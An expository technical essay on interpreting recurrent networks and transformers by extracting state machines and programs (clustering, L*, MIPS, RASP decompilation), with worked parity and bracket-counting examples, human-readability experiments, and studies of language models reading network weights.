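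The order of rewriting and rounding also matters. Rounding the recurrent weights of p and q up, to one decimal place, turns 0.75 into 0.8 and 0.25 into 0.3. Each weight changes by only 0.05, but the self-loop of s becomes 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. Without input, the stored total then grows by 10% at every step and reaches 2.6 times its correct value after ten steps. If the rewrite comes first, rounding to one decimal place changes nothing, because the self-loop weights are already 1 and 0.5.

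## Merging neurons into states and programs

A graph of neurons needs a node for every value the network stores, even when the weights are simple. In a state diagram, each node instead represents a hidden state of the whole network, so the person drawing it has to decide which hidden states to treat as the same.

### Parity, from hidden vectors to two states

The parity of a bit string is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. This small network outputs the parity of all the bits so far:

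uₜ = ReLU(uₜ₋₁ − 2vₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

vₜ = ReLU(uₜ₋₁ − 2vₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 1)

yₜ = uₜ − 2vₜ

Both neurons start at 0. To find every hidden state, begin at (0, 0), try a 0 and a 1 as the next input, and do the same for each new vector that turns up. The search ends after three vectors:

| Hidden vector (u, v) | Output | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
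| (2, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

This is already a correct machine with three states. But (0, 0) and (2, 1) have the same output and the same next states, so no later input can ever distinguish them. Merging them gives the smallest possible machine:

| State | Output | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | Stay | Go to odd |
| Odd | 1 | Stay | Go to even |

A standard procedure called minimization merges states in larger tables. It puts states with the same output in one group, splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same input, and repeats until no group splits. Each remaining group becomes one state. Like an exact rewrite, minimization never changes an output.

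The two-state diagram discards information about the network. When the parity is even, the network is in (2, 1) if the last bit was 1 and in (0, 0) otherwise, but the diagram doesn't distinguish these two states.

### Clustering the hidden states

A trained network rarely returns to exactly the same vector. It might reach (0.98, 0.01) after one string and (1.03, 0) after another, instead of (1, 0) both times, so a table with a row for each vector might never end. The person extracting the machine has to treat nearby vectors as one state. This is a kind of rounding and can cause the same kinds of error.

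Giles and colleagues introduced clustering for this purpose in the early 1990s. Omlin and Giles (1996) used a version that cuts each neuron's range into q equal intervals, which divides the hidden space of n neurons into qⁿ boxes. The algorithm starts in the box that contains the initial state, feeds in each possible symbol, and continues from every new box it reaches. One sample vector determines the transitions and the accept or reject label for its whole box.

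A box that is too large may contain vectors that behave differently from the one representing it, but using smaller boxes can produce too many of them. Omlin and Giles worked with about eight neurons, which make 256 boxes when q is 2. With the same q, fifty neurons make about 10¹⁵. When Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tried the method on networks of that size and larger, they could not extract a complete automaton in 1,000 seconds, and the partial ones often had over 60,000 states.

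Another option is k-means, which sorts the vectors into k clusters around k centres. On random inputs to the parity network, the best two clusters by distance put (0, 0) and (1, 0) together, because (2, 1) is further away. No single output is correct for both vectors in that cluster. With three clusters, k-means can separate all three vectors, and minimization then merges the right two. Starting with too many clusters is therefore safer than starting with too few, provided there are enough samples to fill in the extra rows.

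### Queries and counterexamples

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* avoids choosing the number of states in advance. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav use L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an unknown automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the unknown automaton accepts a particular string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, requests a counterexample, which is a string that the proposed automaton classifies wrongly.

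Running the network answers a membership query. An equivalence query is much harder because there are infinitely many strings to check. The method approximates the answer by building a second, rougher automaton from the network's hidden states, initially treating the whole hidden space as one region. It follows both automata in parallel and, whenever they conflict, runs the network to see which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* receives a counterexample. If the rougher one is wrong, the method divides a region and compares the automata again.

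Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, and the final automaton contains only states needed to reproduce something the network did. The method found the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages. On random languages, it recovered the exact target automaton in 36 of 54 experiments.

It also exposed mistakes in networks with perfect test scores. An LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but extraction soon showed that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Extraction never produced a readable description of this network, however. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the next revision ran out of time.

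Even when the proposed and rough automata agree completely, they may both differ from the network. Weiss and colleagues leave a guarantee of equivalence to future work.

### Merging states during extraction and training

Merrill and Tsilivis extract an automaton by starting with too many states and merging similar ones. They sample some strings and build a tree with one state for each prefix, so "aa" and "ab" share the state for "a". Each state records whether the network accepts the prefix, along with the network's hidden vector. The tree is correct for every prefix it contains but can't classify other strings. They then merge two states if the network accepts both or rejects both and their hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction. Merging creates loops, which let the automaton handle strings of any length.

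The user sets a threshold for how close the directions must be. In a test on the language that repeats "ab", a loose threshold caused so much merging that the machine accepted only the empty string. A strict threshold gave a correct machine with many redundant states, and minimization reduced it to two states. With 300 sample strings and a strict threshold, the method found the correct automaton in every run for six of the seven Tomita grammars and in three of five runs for the other.

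Networks were easier to convert if training continued after they reached perfect accuracy. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) offer an explanation in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*. They trained a network of 100 ReLU neurons to compute parity on every bit string of up to ten bits, and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. The automaton first grew into a full tree, with a separate state for each string, as one would expect from memorization. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged to make the automaton finite, the network could handle strings of every length tested, up to 10,000 bits.

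The explanation relies on nearby hidden vectors producing similar outputs. If two strings require the same outputs from now on, and the network already answers correctly for one of them, moving the other string's vector closer also improves its answer, so gradient descent can pull the two together. All 103,460 merged pairs did require the same outputs for every possible continuation.

Merging isn't guaranteed, though. With too little data or large initial weights, the network learned its training strings perfectly but performed at chance on strings of 100 bits. Even the successful network kept many redundant states, which minimization reduced to two, "even" and "odd".

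### Which diagram is smaller?

The 100-neuron parity network has 10,000 recurrent weights, so its state diagram is much simpler than the network itself. But a state diagram can also be more complex than its network. Tanh neurons with very large weights settle close to −1 or +1, so n of them can have up to 2ⁿ hidden states. A diagram for 16 such neurons could need 65,536 nodes.

The number of states can be as high as 2ⁿ, but the actual number depends on how many combinations of facts the network has to store. For example, twenty copies of the two-neuron network above can track the parity of 20 separate bit streams and output all 20 parities. A reader who understands one copy understands them all. But the state diagram needs 2²⁰ states, over a million, one for each combination of parities. Minimization can't remove any, because each combination has a different output.

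### Casey's theorem and Kolen's objection

An extracted machine might reflect the network's own organization, or it might be a product of how someone divided the hidden space. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives a condition under which the network must be organized like the machine. If an RNN recognizes a regular language (one that some finite-state machine can recognize) robustly, meaning that small errors in its hidden state never cause a wrong verdict, then its hidden space must contain separate regions that correspond to the machine's states. Inputs must also move the network between these regions as they move the machine between states.

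If two strings lead to different states of the smallest automaton, the automaton accepts some continuation after one string and rejects it after the other. If the network's hidden vectors for the two strings were so close that a small error could turn one into the other, the network would sometimes misclassify that continuation. A robust network therefore has to keep the vectors apart.

Kolen had already warned in *Fool's Gold* that extraction can produce machines that the network doesn't implement. The paper attributes this to sensitivity to initial conditions, where tiny differences between hidden states grow, and to the observer's use of discrete measurements.

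A network with one hidden value shows both. Let the value start at 1, halve at each opening bracket and double at each closing bracket. With k brackets still open, it is 1/2ᵏ. An observer who cuts the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals gets a different machine for each number of intervals:

| Intervals | Depths with their own state | States in total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 to 3 | 5 |
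| 1,024 | 0 to 10 | 12 |

All greater depths share the lowest interval. In exact arithmetic the network has no maximum depth, so each machine's depth limit comes from the observer. The network also amplifies tiny differences. Its values at depths 10 and 11 are less than 0.0005 apart, but after ten closing brackets they become 1 and 0.5.

This example doesn't contradict Casey's theorem, because the network isn't robust. An error of 0.0005 could make it confuse depth 10 with depth 11. Also, no finite-state machine can match brackets to unlimited depth. In practice, someone has to test a network's robustness separately, because a clean diagram is not evidence of it.

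Experiments with trained networks also support Kolen's concern. Omlin and Giles could extract several different automata from the same network, and Merrill and Tsilivis's machine changed with the threshold. When Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on balanced brackets, every automaton that L* proposed worked up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one, eventually to 8. Randomly sampled counterexamples raised it only to 2 for the GRU and 3 for the LSTM. The depth therefore depended partly on how thoroughly the researchers searched for counterexamples.

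### Game-playing networks

In 2018 Koul, Greydanus and Fern extracted finite-state machines from RNNs that played Atari games. They inserted small networks that forced each hidden state and each observation into a short list of −1s, 0s and 1s, then fine-tuned the result. From this they built a Moore machine, which attaches an output to each state, here a move in the game. After minimization, a machine that played Pong perfectly had three states and ten kinds of observation. In some other games, the network in effect ignored the screen and played a fixed routine, which its score alone would not have revealed.

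Danesh, Koul and colleagues returned to these machines in 2021 and argued that minimization had gone too far, because it could merge states with different roles in the game, much as it hides the last bit in the parity example. They instead started from the unminimized machines and looked for simplifications that preserved the policy's decision points.

### Machines for numbers and words

So far, each input has been one of a few symbols. If the inputs are real numbers, a table can't have a column for each. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) labels the edges with intervals instead. If the first inputs in four runs are 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3, one edge labelled "1.4 to 3.39" can cover them all. The user first divides the possible inputs into classes, such as negative and non-negative, and an edge can't combine numbers from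 different classes. The rest of the method follows Merrill and Tsilivis.

Slimi and colleagues tested it on versions of the Tomita grammars in which numbers from −10 to 10 replace the two symbols. The extracted automata had one to four states and matched the networks on all the test sequences. But only the sign of each number matters in these languages, so a user who divides the inputs at zero has already supplied the important distinction and reduced the task to the original two-symbol problem. If the division is too coarse, sequences that the network accepts and sequences that it rejects can follow the same path through the tree, and the user has to try a finer division.

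The vocabulary of a natural language is finite, but so large that most combinations of state and word never occur in a sample. *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (2022) identifies these gaps as a major cause of inaccurate extraction and estimates the missing transitions. Its automata attach numerical weights to transitions, so they represent degrees of confidence as well as acceptance.

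Ginn and colleagues had more success with a smaller alphabet, the letters within words. They trained RNNs to produce inflected forms, such as "runs" from "run" plus tags for person, number and tense. A training penalty pushed the hidden states toward forming clusters. They then grouped the states with k-means and split any cluster in which the same input led to different next clusters.

On new words in 22 languages, the resulting transducers were between 38% and 99% accurate. The Cebuano transducer matched the 86.5% accuracy of one written by hand, but had 280 states instead of 30. The method did much worse at predicting pronunciation, with accuracies from 6% to 60%. One reason is that the network reads from left to right and must output a sound for the "c" in "cat" or "cent" before it reaches the next letter.

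Ginn and colleagues wanted accurate transducers, so they compared the transducers' outputs with the correct words rather than with the RNN's outputs. Their results are good evidence that clustering can work on real data, but weaker evidence that the transducers describe the networks.

### From states to programs with MIPS

A program needs far fewer parts than a state diagram when the network remembers several independent things, because each can have its own variable. MIPS uses the hidden states to find these variables.

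Michaud and colleagues first search for the smallest RNN that can do the task. Five numbers describe its shape: the size of the hidden state, and the width and depth of both the part that updates the state and the part that computes the output. This gives about 75 million possible shapes. MIPS tries larger and larger networks, training each from five random starting points, until one gets all 65,536 examples in a test batch right. It then uses binary search to look for a smaller one that also works. A single hidden value was enough for 16 of the 62 tasks, while the largest hidden state needed 81 values.

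After the normalizers have simplified the weights, MIPS tries to match the hidden states to bits or whole numbers. Hidden states that represent b bits should form 2ᵇ clusters. MIPS tries every way of assigning bit strings to these clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 ways for four clusters, 40,320 for eight and about 21 trillion for sixteen. This growth may be why MIPS could find the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four. For the last four, the network has to store the current answer as well as the last three bits, which makes sixteen combinations.

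For whole numbers, MIPS looks for a regular grid. If the hidden values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so each value is 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5. MIPS finds the spacing with a version of Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors, which works here even though k = 3 is missing from the sample. With several dimensions, it compares the volumes of cells in the grid.

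MIPS can now write the network as lookup tables that give the new variables and the output for every combination in the data. The last step, symbolic regression, searches for a short formula that reproduces each table. For bits, one candidate is a logical formula that lists every case in which the answer is 1. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, MIPS also tries a formula based on their sum. For whole numbers, it tries a linear formula first and, if none fits, searches combinations of ten basic operations.

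When the task was to add two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, or two bits. These are the main lines of the program that MIPS produced:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here c and d are the next bits of the two numbers, b is the carry, a is the output and `^` means XOR. To add 3 and 1, start with the rightmost bits:

| Bits c and d | Old carry | Output | New carry |
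|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read from right to left, the outputs form 100, which is binary for 4. The program uses the usual method of column addition, and the team proved it correct for all binary inputs.

MIPS found correct programs for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model when the team ran the comparison in January 2024, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. The comparison is too old to show how current language models would perform. The team left out tasks that the RNNs couldn't learn, so all 62 networks had perfect test accuracy, and inaccurate networks can't explain any of MIPS's 30 failures.

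Michaud and colleagues describe two main reasons for failure. One is that noise and nonlinearity can put a few wrong whole numbers in a lookup table. This happened when the task was to subtract the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current one. A person could guess the formula from the table despite the errors, but MIPS requires a formula that fits every row.

The other is continuous computation. MIPS assumes that the network is a finite-state machine, but an RNN can also store information in values that vary smoothly. MIPS failed for this reason when the task was to output the most common number so far. Such a network has no clusters or grid points to find, and forcing its values into a grid would create the kind of illusory machine that Kolen warned about.

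### Decompiling transformers

Transformers have no hidden state, so they have no obvious state diagram. van Rossem and Saxe looked for merging in a small transformer and found no clear pattern in its hidden layer, but did find one in its attention. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, convert transformers directly into programs. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

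One method first translates the whole model exactly into a program, which is possible if a fixed linear operation can replace each normalization step. The program has separate variables for the different paths through the model, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. The method then prunes the program and replaces the remaining tables of numbers with simple named operations where possible. MIPS is riskier because it must find the right discrete variables before it can produce any program.

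A four-layer transformer had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Its exact translation had 16,201,616 lines, which pruning reduced to three. Those three lines calculate each character's share of the string and choose the character with the largest share. The translation of a one-layer transformer trained on the same task started with 56 lines and ended as an equivalent program.

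The researchers counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. By this standard, they decompiled models for eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and for nine of 14 formal languages. The method succeeded only on models that also worked on strings longer than those in training.

Huang and colleagues regard those failures as informative, since a model without a general rule may have no short program to find. This is a serious limitation for an auditor, because models with irregular behaviour most need explaining. Even a program that passes at 90% could miss an error that affects one input in 20.

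## What people can read from the finished graphs

MIPS and automaton extraction produce their programs and diagrams automatically. Primozic instead studied the pruned bonsai graphs by eye, watched them run, and wrote equivalent programs by hand. This was easy for the delay network and became harder as the tasks grew more complex. Primozic always knew which function the network had learned, so these cases test whether a person can work out how a graph computes a known function, which is easier than discovering what an unfamiliar graph does.

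### Repeating a pattern with two bits

For the network that repeats −1, −1, 1 without any input, Primozic expected a ring of three neurons that started at those values and passed them around. The trained network needed only two state nodes. With true for +1 and false for −1, it does the same as this program:

```
S0, S1 = True, False
while True:
    print(S1)
    S0, S1 = (S0 == S1), (not S0)
```

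The last line computes both new values from the old ones. `S0 == S1` is XNOR, so each update takes a single Ameo neuron.

| Step | S0 | S1 | Output | New S0 | New S1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | −1 | False | False |
| 2 | False | False | −1 | True | True |
| 3 | True | True | 1 | True | False |

After step 3 the bits return to their starting values, so the pattern repeats. Primozic also gives the logic as equations, in which the output is S1 after the update. The equations start the pattern one symbol later when read from the first update onwards.

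This graph is smaller than the ring but harder to read. A reader could see the pattern −1, −1, 1 in the ring's starting values, but has to trace this graph to find it.

The two bits have four combinations, and the pattern uses only three. The logic also shows that in the fourth, where S0 is false and S1 is true, the update leaves both bits unchanged, so the network would output 1 forever. The outputs would never reveal this because the network doesn't reach that state from its trained starting values, but anyone who changed those values would need to know about it.

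### Holding the output at 1

In another task, an input of 1 should set the output to 1 and hold it there for two more steps. At other times the network should pass its input through. Primozic read the graph as this program, where `x` is the current input:

```
S0, S1 = True, False
for x in inputs:
    print((not S0) or S1 or x)
    S0, S1 = (not x), not (S0 or x)
```

S0 is true if the previous input was −1. S1 is true if the previous input was −1 and the one before it was 1. The output therefore checks for a 1 in three places: the previous input, the input two steps back, and the current input. A single 1 followed by −1s gives this run:

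| Step | Input | S0 | S1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | True | False | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | False | False | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | True | True | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | True | False | −1 |

One neuron computes the whole three-input condition. Primozic had known this was possible but not whether training would find it, and was pleased that it did. For example, the neuron can use weights of −1 on S0, 1 on S1 and 1 on the input, with a bias of 4. The total is then 1 if all three checks fail, and 3, 5 or 7 otherwise. Ameo maps 1 to −1 and the other totals to +1.

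Readers can also tell from the logic that a second 1 during the hold restarts it. The task description leaves this slightly open, and Primozic's sample sequence doesn't show it because the 1s are four steps apart. The program outputs 1 whenever any of the last three inputs was 1, so the inputs 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 give four 1s and then a −1.

### Counting brackets in steps of 0.04

The next network reads brackets, encoded as −1 for opening and 1 for closing. It should output 1 whenever the brackets so far balance and −1 otherwise. A finite-state machine needs one state per nesting depth, so it needs nine states to handle depths of 0 to 8, while the bonsai network used two state nodes.

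The depth counter goes down by 0.04 at each opening bracket and up by 0.04 at each closing one. Primozic had to switch to the straight-line version of Ameo to make this work, and training kept the counter within Ameo's middle section, between −1 and 1. That range fits at most 50 steps of 0.04, or 25 if the counter starts at zero. A reader can't work out this limit from the edges alone and has to combine the step size with the shape of Ameo.

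The constants are also easy to misread. A reader who forgot that Ameo reverses signs in that range would mistake a counter for an oscillator. Because of the reversal, a neuron with a self-loop of −1 keeps its value, while one with a self-loop of 1 flips its value at every step.

The second state node is an oscillator that alternates between slightly positive and slightly negative values. The output becomes 1 when the counter and the oscillator together cross a threshold. Primozic wasn't sure why the network needs the oscillator.

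A possible reason is that brackets can balance only after an even number of symbols. The depth is even after an even number of symbols and odd after an odd number, so the oscillator can help to separate depth 0 from depth 1. Suppose the counter starts at 0, and the oscillator adds 0.02 after an even number of symbols and subtracts 0.02 after an odd number:

| Depth | Counter | Counter plus oscillator |
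|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| 2 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| 3 | −0.12 | −0.14 |

The gap between "balanced" and the nearest unbalanced depth doubles from 0.04 to 0.08, so the threshold doesn't have to be as sharp. If this idea is right, freezing the oscillator should make the graph less reliable at distinguishing depth 1 from depth 0.

Small differences between constants also matter here, because errors build up in a running sum. If closing brackets added 0.041 instead of 0.04 and the counter otherwise kept its value exactly, it would drift by a whole level after 40 pairs of brackets.

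Primozic trained the network only on valid strings with a limited depth, so the training data had no unmatched closing brackets. Under this reading, the string ")(" would move the counter up and then back down to its starting value in an even number of steps. If the output depends only on the counter and the oscillator, the network would wrongly classify this string as balanced. The gap would be easier to notice in a state diagram made from the training strings, because the diagram's "balanced" state would have no edge for a closing bracket.

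### A network that was only half understood

The hardest task had three inputs. Each time the first input was 1, the network had to move to the next of four modes: XOR, AND, NOR and NAND. It then had to apply the current mode's gate to the other two inputs. Primozic made the network larger, added a second cell, and got a usable graph only after many failed attempts.

The graph had two fairly distinct parts. The mode-changing input led into a group of state nodes with many connections among themselves, which suggested that this part stored the mode. To check, Primozic added a tool that plots the values of chosen nodes over time, like the logic analyser that an engineer uses on a circuit. Two signals turned out to matter:

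| Position in the cycle | Three-level signal | Two-level signal |
|---|---|---|
| First | Low | High |
| Second | Zero | High |
| Third | High | Low |
| Fourth | Zero | Low |

Both signals change only when the first input triggers a change, and they repeat after the fourth position. The three-level signal is zero in both the second and fourth positions, so the network needs the two-level signal to distinguish them. Primozic describes the two-level signal as having a period of two, but the sequence in the table takes four changes to repeat. If it alternated at every change, both signals would have the same values in the second and fourth positions.

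Primozic did not understand the other half of the graph, which combines the mode with the two remaining inputs. It contains chains of neurons with many inputs, including two neurons with six each. A truth table for six binary inputs has 64 rows, or 96 if one input has three levels. Some of the six inputs were redundant, and Primozic was disappointed that training had not merged them.

Understanding the counter is still useful for checking the rest of the network. With four modes and three input bits, a single step has only 32 cases. Testing them all would establish the network's behaviour on sequences of any length, but only if someone first showed that the remaining state nodes hold no other memory that affects its answers. Even then, the test would not explain how the output half works.

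### Why one half was easier than the other

The two halves came from the same training run and used the same kind of node, so the node rule can't explain the difference. The counter had one controlling input and a few signals with clear levels, and it could be studied separately from the rest. The output half had no obvious smaller parts and a higher fan-in (more inputs per node).

Seeing live values helped readers understand a network's memory more than its logic. Primozic's drawings colour each node and edge by its current value, which makes it easy to follow a bit around a loop, and a plot of a counter quickly shows its cycle. For a neuron with six inputs, the colours show how it responded in one case but not which inputs its output depended on.

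Redundant nodes also made more work for the reader. Two of the counter's state nodes carry the same signal with opposite signs, although at first they look like separate pieces of memory. A reader who notices this can remove one node and start its outgoing edges from the other, with their signs reversed.

### Experiments on following a calculation

Primozic was just one expert, reading graphs from a self-designed project. Controlled experiments give a better idea of what other people can understand, although the ones below used simpler models or plain network diagrams instead of RNNs.

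Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out a model's answer by hand. They then changed one of the inputs slightly and asked for the new answer. Each person saw a decision tree, a logistic regression (in effect a single neuron) and a small ReLU network. The tree was a diagram, while the other two were worksheets that guided people through the arithmetic. The analysis included the 930 people who passed a basic addition check and said they had tried fully:

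| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

For the neural network, the result after the change was not clearly better than guessing. This is a bad sign for audits, because auditors often ask what would happen if one input were different.

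Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that each calculation needed. People took longer as the count rose, sometimes more than 30 minutes for a neural network. Decision trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which suggests a limit somewhere around 100 operations, but the experiment had no other type of model of that size, so they may have failed because the models were neural networks.

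Recurrence makes such a limit more serious because the operations repeat at every step. The two updates in the −1, −1, 1 network take about seven operations per step: three multiplications, two additions and two activations. At that rate, a person would reach 100 operations after about 14 steps. A reader can avoid this by noticing that the state repeats after three steps, but a worksheet for one input doesn't encourage looking for repetition.

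In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the explanation instead of the model. Participants used if-then rules to choose food or medicine for imaginary aliens, so that outside knowledge couldn't help. Across six experiments, the researchers recruited 900 people and included results only from the 367 who did well enough on practice questions.

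Introducing new concepts added about 20 seconds to response time, making the rules longer added about 10, and repeating the same terms added a few at most. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy before speed, so extra difficulty showed up as extra time. Questions about changed inputs were again the hardest, and people answered them less accurately than questions that only asked for the system's answer.

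People were about 8 to 13 seconds faster when longer rules spelled out a recurring idea each time than when the rules defined and named it separately. If the same is true of graphs, labelling a group of nodes "mode counter" could slow down someone who needs a single answer. I still expect the label to help someone who studies the graph for hours, since they learn the name once and reuse it many times.

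### Experiments on following a path

To find out whether an input can affect an output, an auditor has to follow paths through the graph. Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested a similar skill in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*. They asked 22 people with a background in computer science to find the length of the shortest path between two highlighted nodes in 42 network diagrams. The diagrams had 25 to 175 nodes and two, four or six edges per node.

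People were wrong or unsure more than half the time once the diagrams reached these sizes:

| Edges per node | Nodes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 4 | 75 |
| 6 | 50 |

People did about as well as random guessing on graphs with at least 75 nodes and six edges per node. Measurements of pupil size and brain activity suggested that mental effort rose with difficulty and then fell for the hardest graphs, probably because people gave up.

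These numbers make pruning look very worthwhile. The pruned delay graph has about one edge per node. A drawing of AlgZoo's 16-neuron network would have about 16 edges per node, far more than the densest diagrams in the experiment, though it would also have fewer nodes. The exact thresholds may not carry over, because the diagrams had no direction of flow and participants couldn't highlight connections with a mouse, as readers of an interactive graph can. But finding one path is also much easier than understanding what all the nodes on it compute.

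A table can be a better format than a drawing for a dense network. Yoghourdjian and colleagues describe an experiment by Ghoniem and colleagues, with up to 100 nodes and 3,600 edges, in which tables of connections supported many tasks better than drawings did. The exception was finding paths, which was very difficult in tables at any density. An RNN's weights already form tables like these, so drawing a dense network mainly helps with finding paths, and only if pruning can make them easy to follow.

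There is little other evidence on how large a graph can be before people can't read it. The survey *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018) found that experiments on network diagrams rarely test these limits directly. Researchers seem to assume that certain sizes are readable and use only those.

### Can a language model read the weights instead?

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now ask a language model to predict another model's outputs from an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can make these predictions without using the explanation. For example, it could predict a parity network's outputs from what it learned about parity in training rather than from the graph.

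A more ambitious approach skips the graph and gives the language model the raw weights. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell what a network does from its weights alone. The model read 17,253 weights without tools and identified the network's game as Breakout with 99% confidence.

It got all four games right in that experiment and, in another, all three shapes that a set of image-generating networks had learned to draw. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) regards this as weaker evidence than some of the team's other results, partly because there were few cases. The prompts for the games also labelled the inputs with roles such as "agent" and "obstacles".

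The labels matter because nearly all the weights connect directly to them. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) analyses a game network with a 10-by-10 grid, five types of input per square and 32 neurons in the first layer. The first layer therefore has 16,000 weights, about 93% of the total. Goedecke used three lines of Python to turn these weights into heatmaps of the grid, and argues that a person could recognize at least three of the games from the heatmaps. In Breakout, for instance, the agent's weights lie in a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. A commenter disagreed that the heatmaps were obvious.

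Astra did this without Python, and later tests suggest how. Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, gave it the colour values of a small picture as a list of 45,000 numbers, without saying that it was a picture or giving its width. Astra correctly guessed that it was a playing card, probably the jack of spades. It guessed correctly again when they changed the width from 100 pixels to 94. A model that can find a picture in a list of numbers could also find the layout of a game in the first layer of weights, without following the rest of the calculation.

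One result is harder to explain in this way. After seeing a recording of one failed attempt, Astra repaired a network of about 172,000 weights that controlled a simulated car by changing 3.5% of the weights, again without tools. The original network failed in all 256 test runs, and the repaired version succeeded in all 1,024. This suggests that Astra has some understanding of how the weights affect behaviour, though the evidence is a single edit to a single network.

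Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra read raw weights without tools only for the games, the shapes and the car. For larger networks, it wrote programs to analyse the weights, as a human researcher would. Even with Python, it could not tell from the weights which of two language models was sycophantic, or too eager to agree with users. Once it could see the models' attention patterns on texts of its choice, it chose correctly in all three cases. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so this is only slight evidence that live values help with reading language models as they helped Primozic.

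### Structure without meaning

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, and removed most of the helpful labels. Claude received about 125,000 weights as text and had to say what images the network had learned to classify. It had no tools and no class names. Many of the answers involved CIFAR-10, a very common set of photos of animals and vehicles, or MNIST, a common set of handwritten digits:

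| What the network learned | Network's accuracy | Claude's answer | Claude's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, with the outputs renumbered | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, with the weights shuffled | 8% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Japanese characters | 98% | MNIST | 80% |
| Photos of fast food | 55% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Satellite images | 99.6% | Animal photos | 70% |

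The renumbered network is the most informative case. In CIFAR-10's usual order, the vehicles are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7, which doesn't change how the network works. Claude found that these four outputs belonged together, so it was reading the weights. But it named the outputs by the usual order. It called the car and the truck a deer and a horse, for example, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong.

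Claude made a similar mistake with the satellite network. It correctly found that a feature for dark green favoured output 4, but it called that output "frog" when it was for trees.

Claude's calculations were often impressive. For networks that had stopped training after three updates, it worked out that there had been about three from their stored running variances. The running variance starts at 1 and each update keeps 90% of the old value, so values near 0.9³ = 0.729 suggest three updates. Claude also used information beyond the network's shape, describing a CIFAR-10 network as classifying colour photos and a same-sized network for Japanese characters as classifying greyscale strokes.

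Ahmed concludes that Claude combines accurate local arithmetic with guesses based on familiar datasets. In several sessions, Claude reported that it had not traced most of the middle layers. The evidence is limited because most tests ran only once and none required Claude to calculate the outputs for a particular input. The experiment also doesn't show what Astra would do with the same networks.

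People can also see a graph's structure without knowing what it means. Primozic could call two signals a mode counter because the task had modes. A reader who didn't know the task would find a cycle of four states in the same graph, but would still have to work out what the states were for.

### Calculating one step at a time

*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested whether a language model can calculate a network's outputs from its weights. They trained a three-billion-parameter model specifically for this task, using tiny transformers with about 2,000 parameters each.

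When the language model had to compute the output of a block with two layers of weights in a single pass, its accuracy stopped improving at 45%, a score it could get by using only the input and ignoring the block's weights. The team then split the work into five passes, one for each multiplication by a weight matrix, and used ordinary code to do the remaining operations and pass the results along. Accuracy rose to 99% on transformers that the model had not seen in training. The model could already read the weights, but it couldn't chain the operations internally. A computation graph shows a human reader the same kind of chain.

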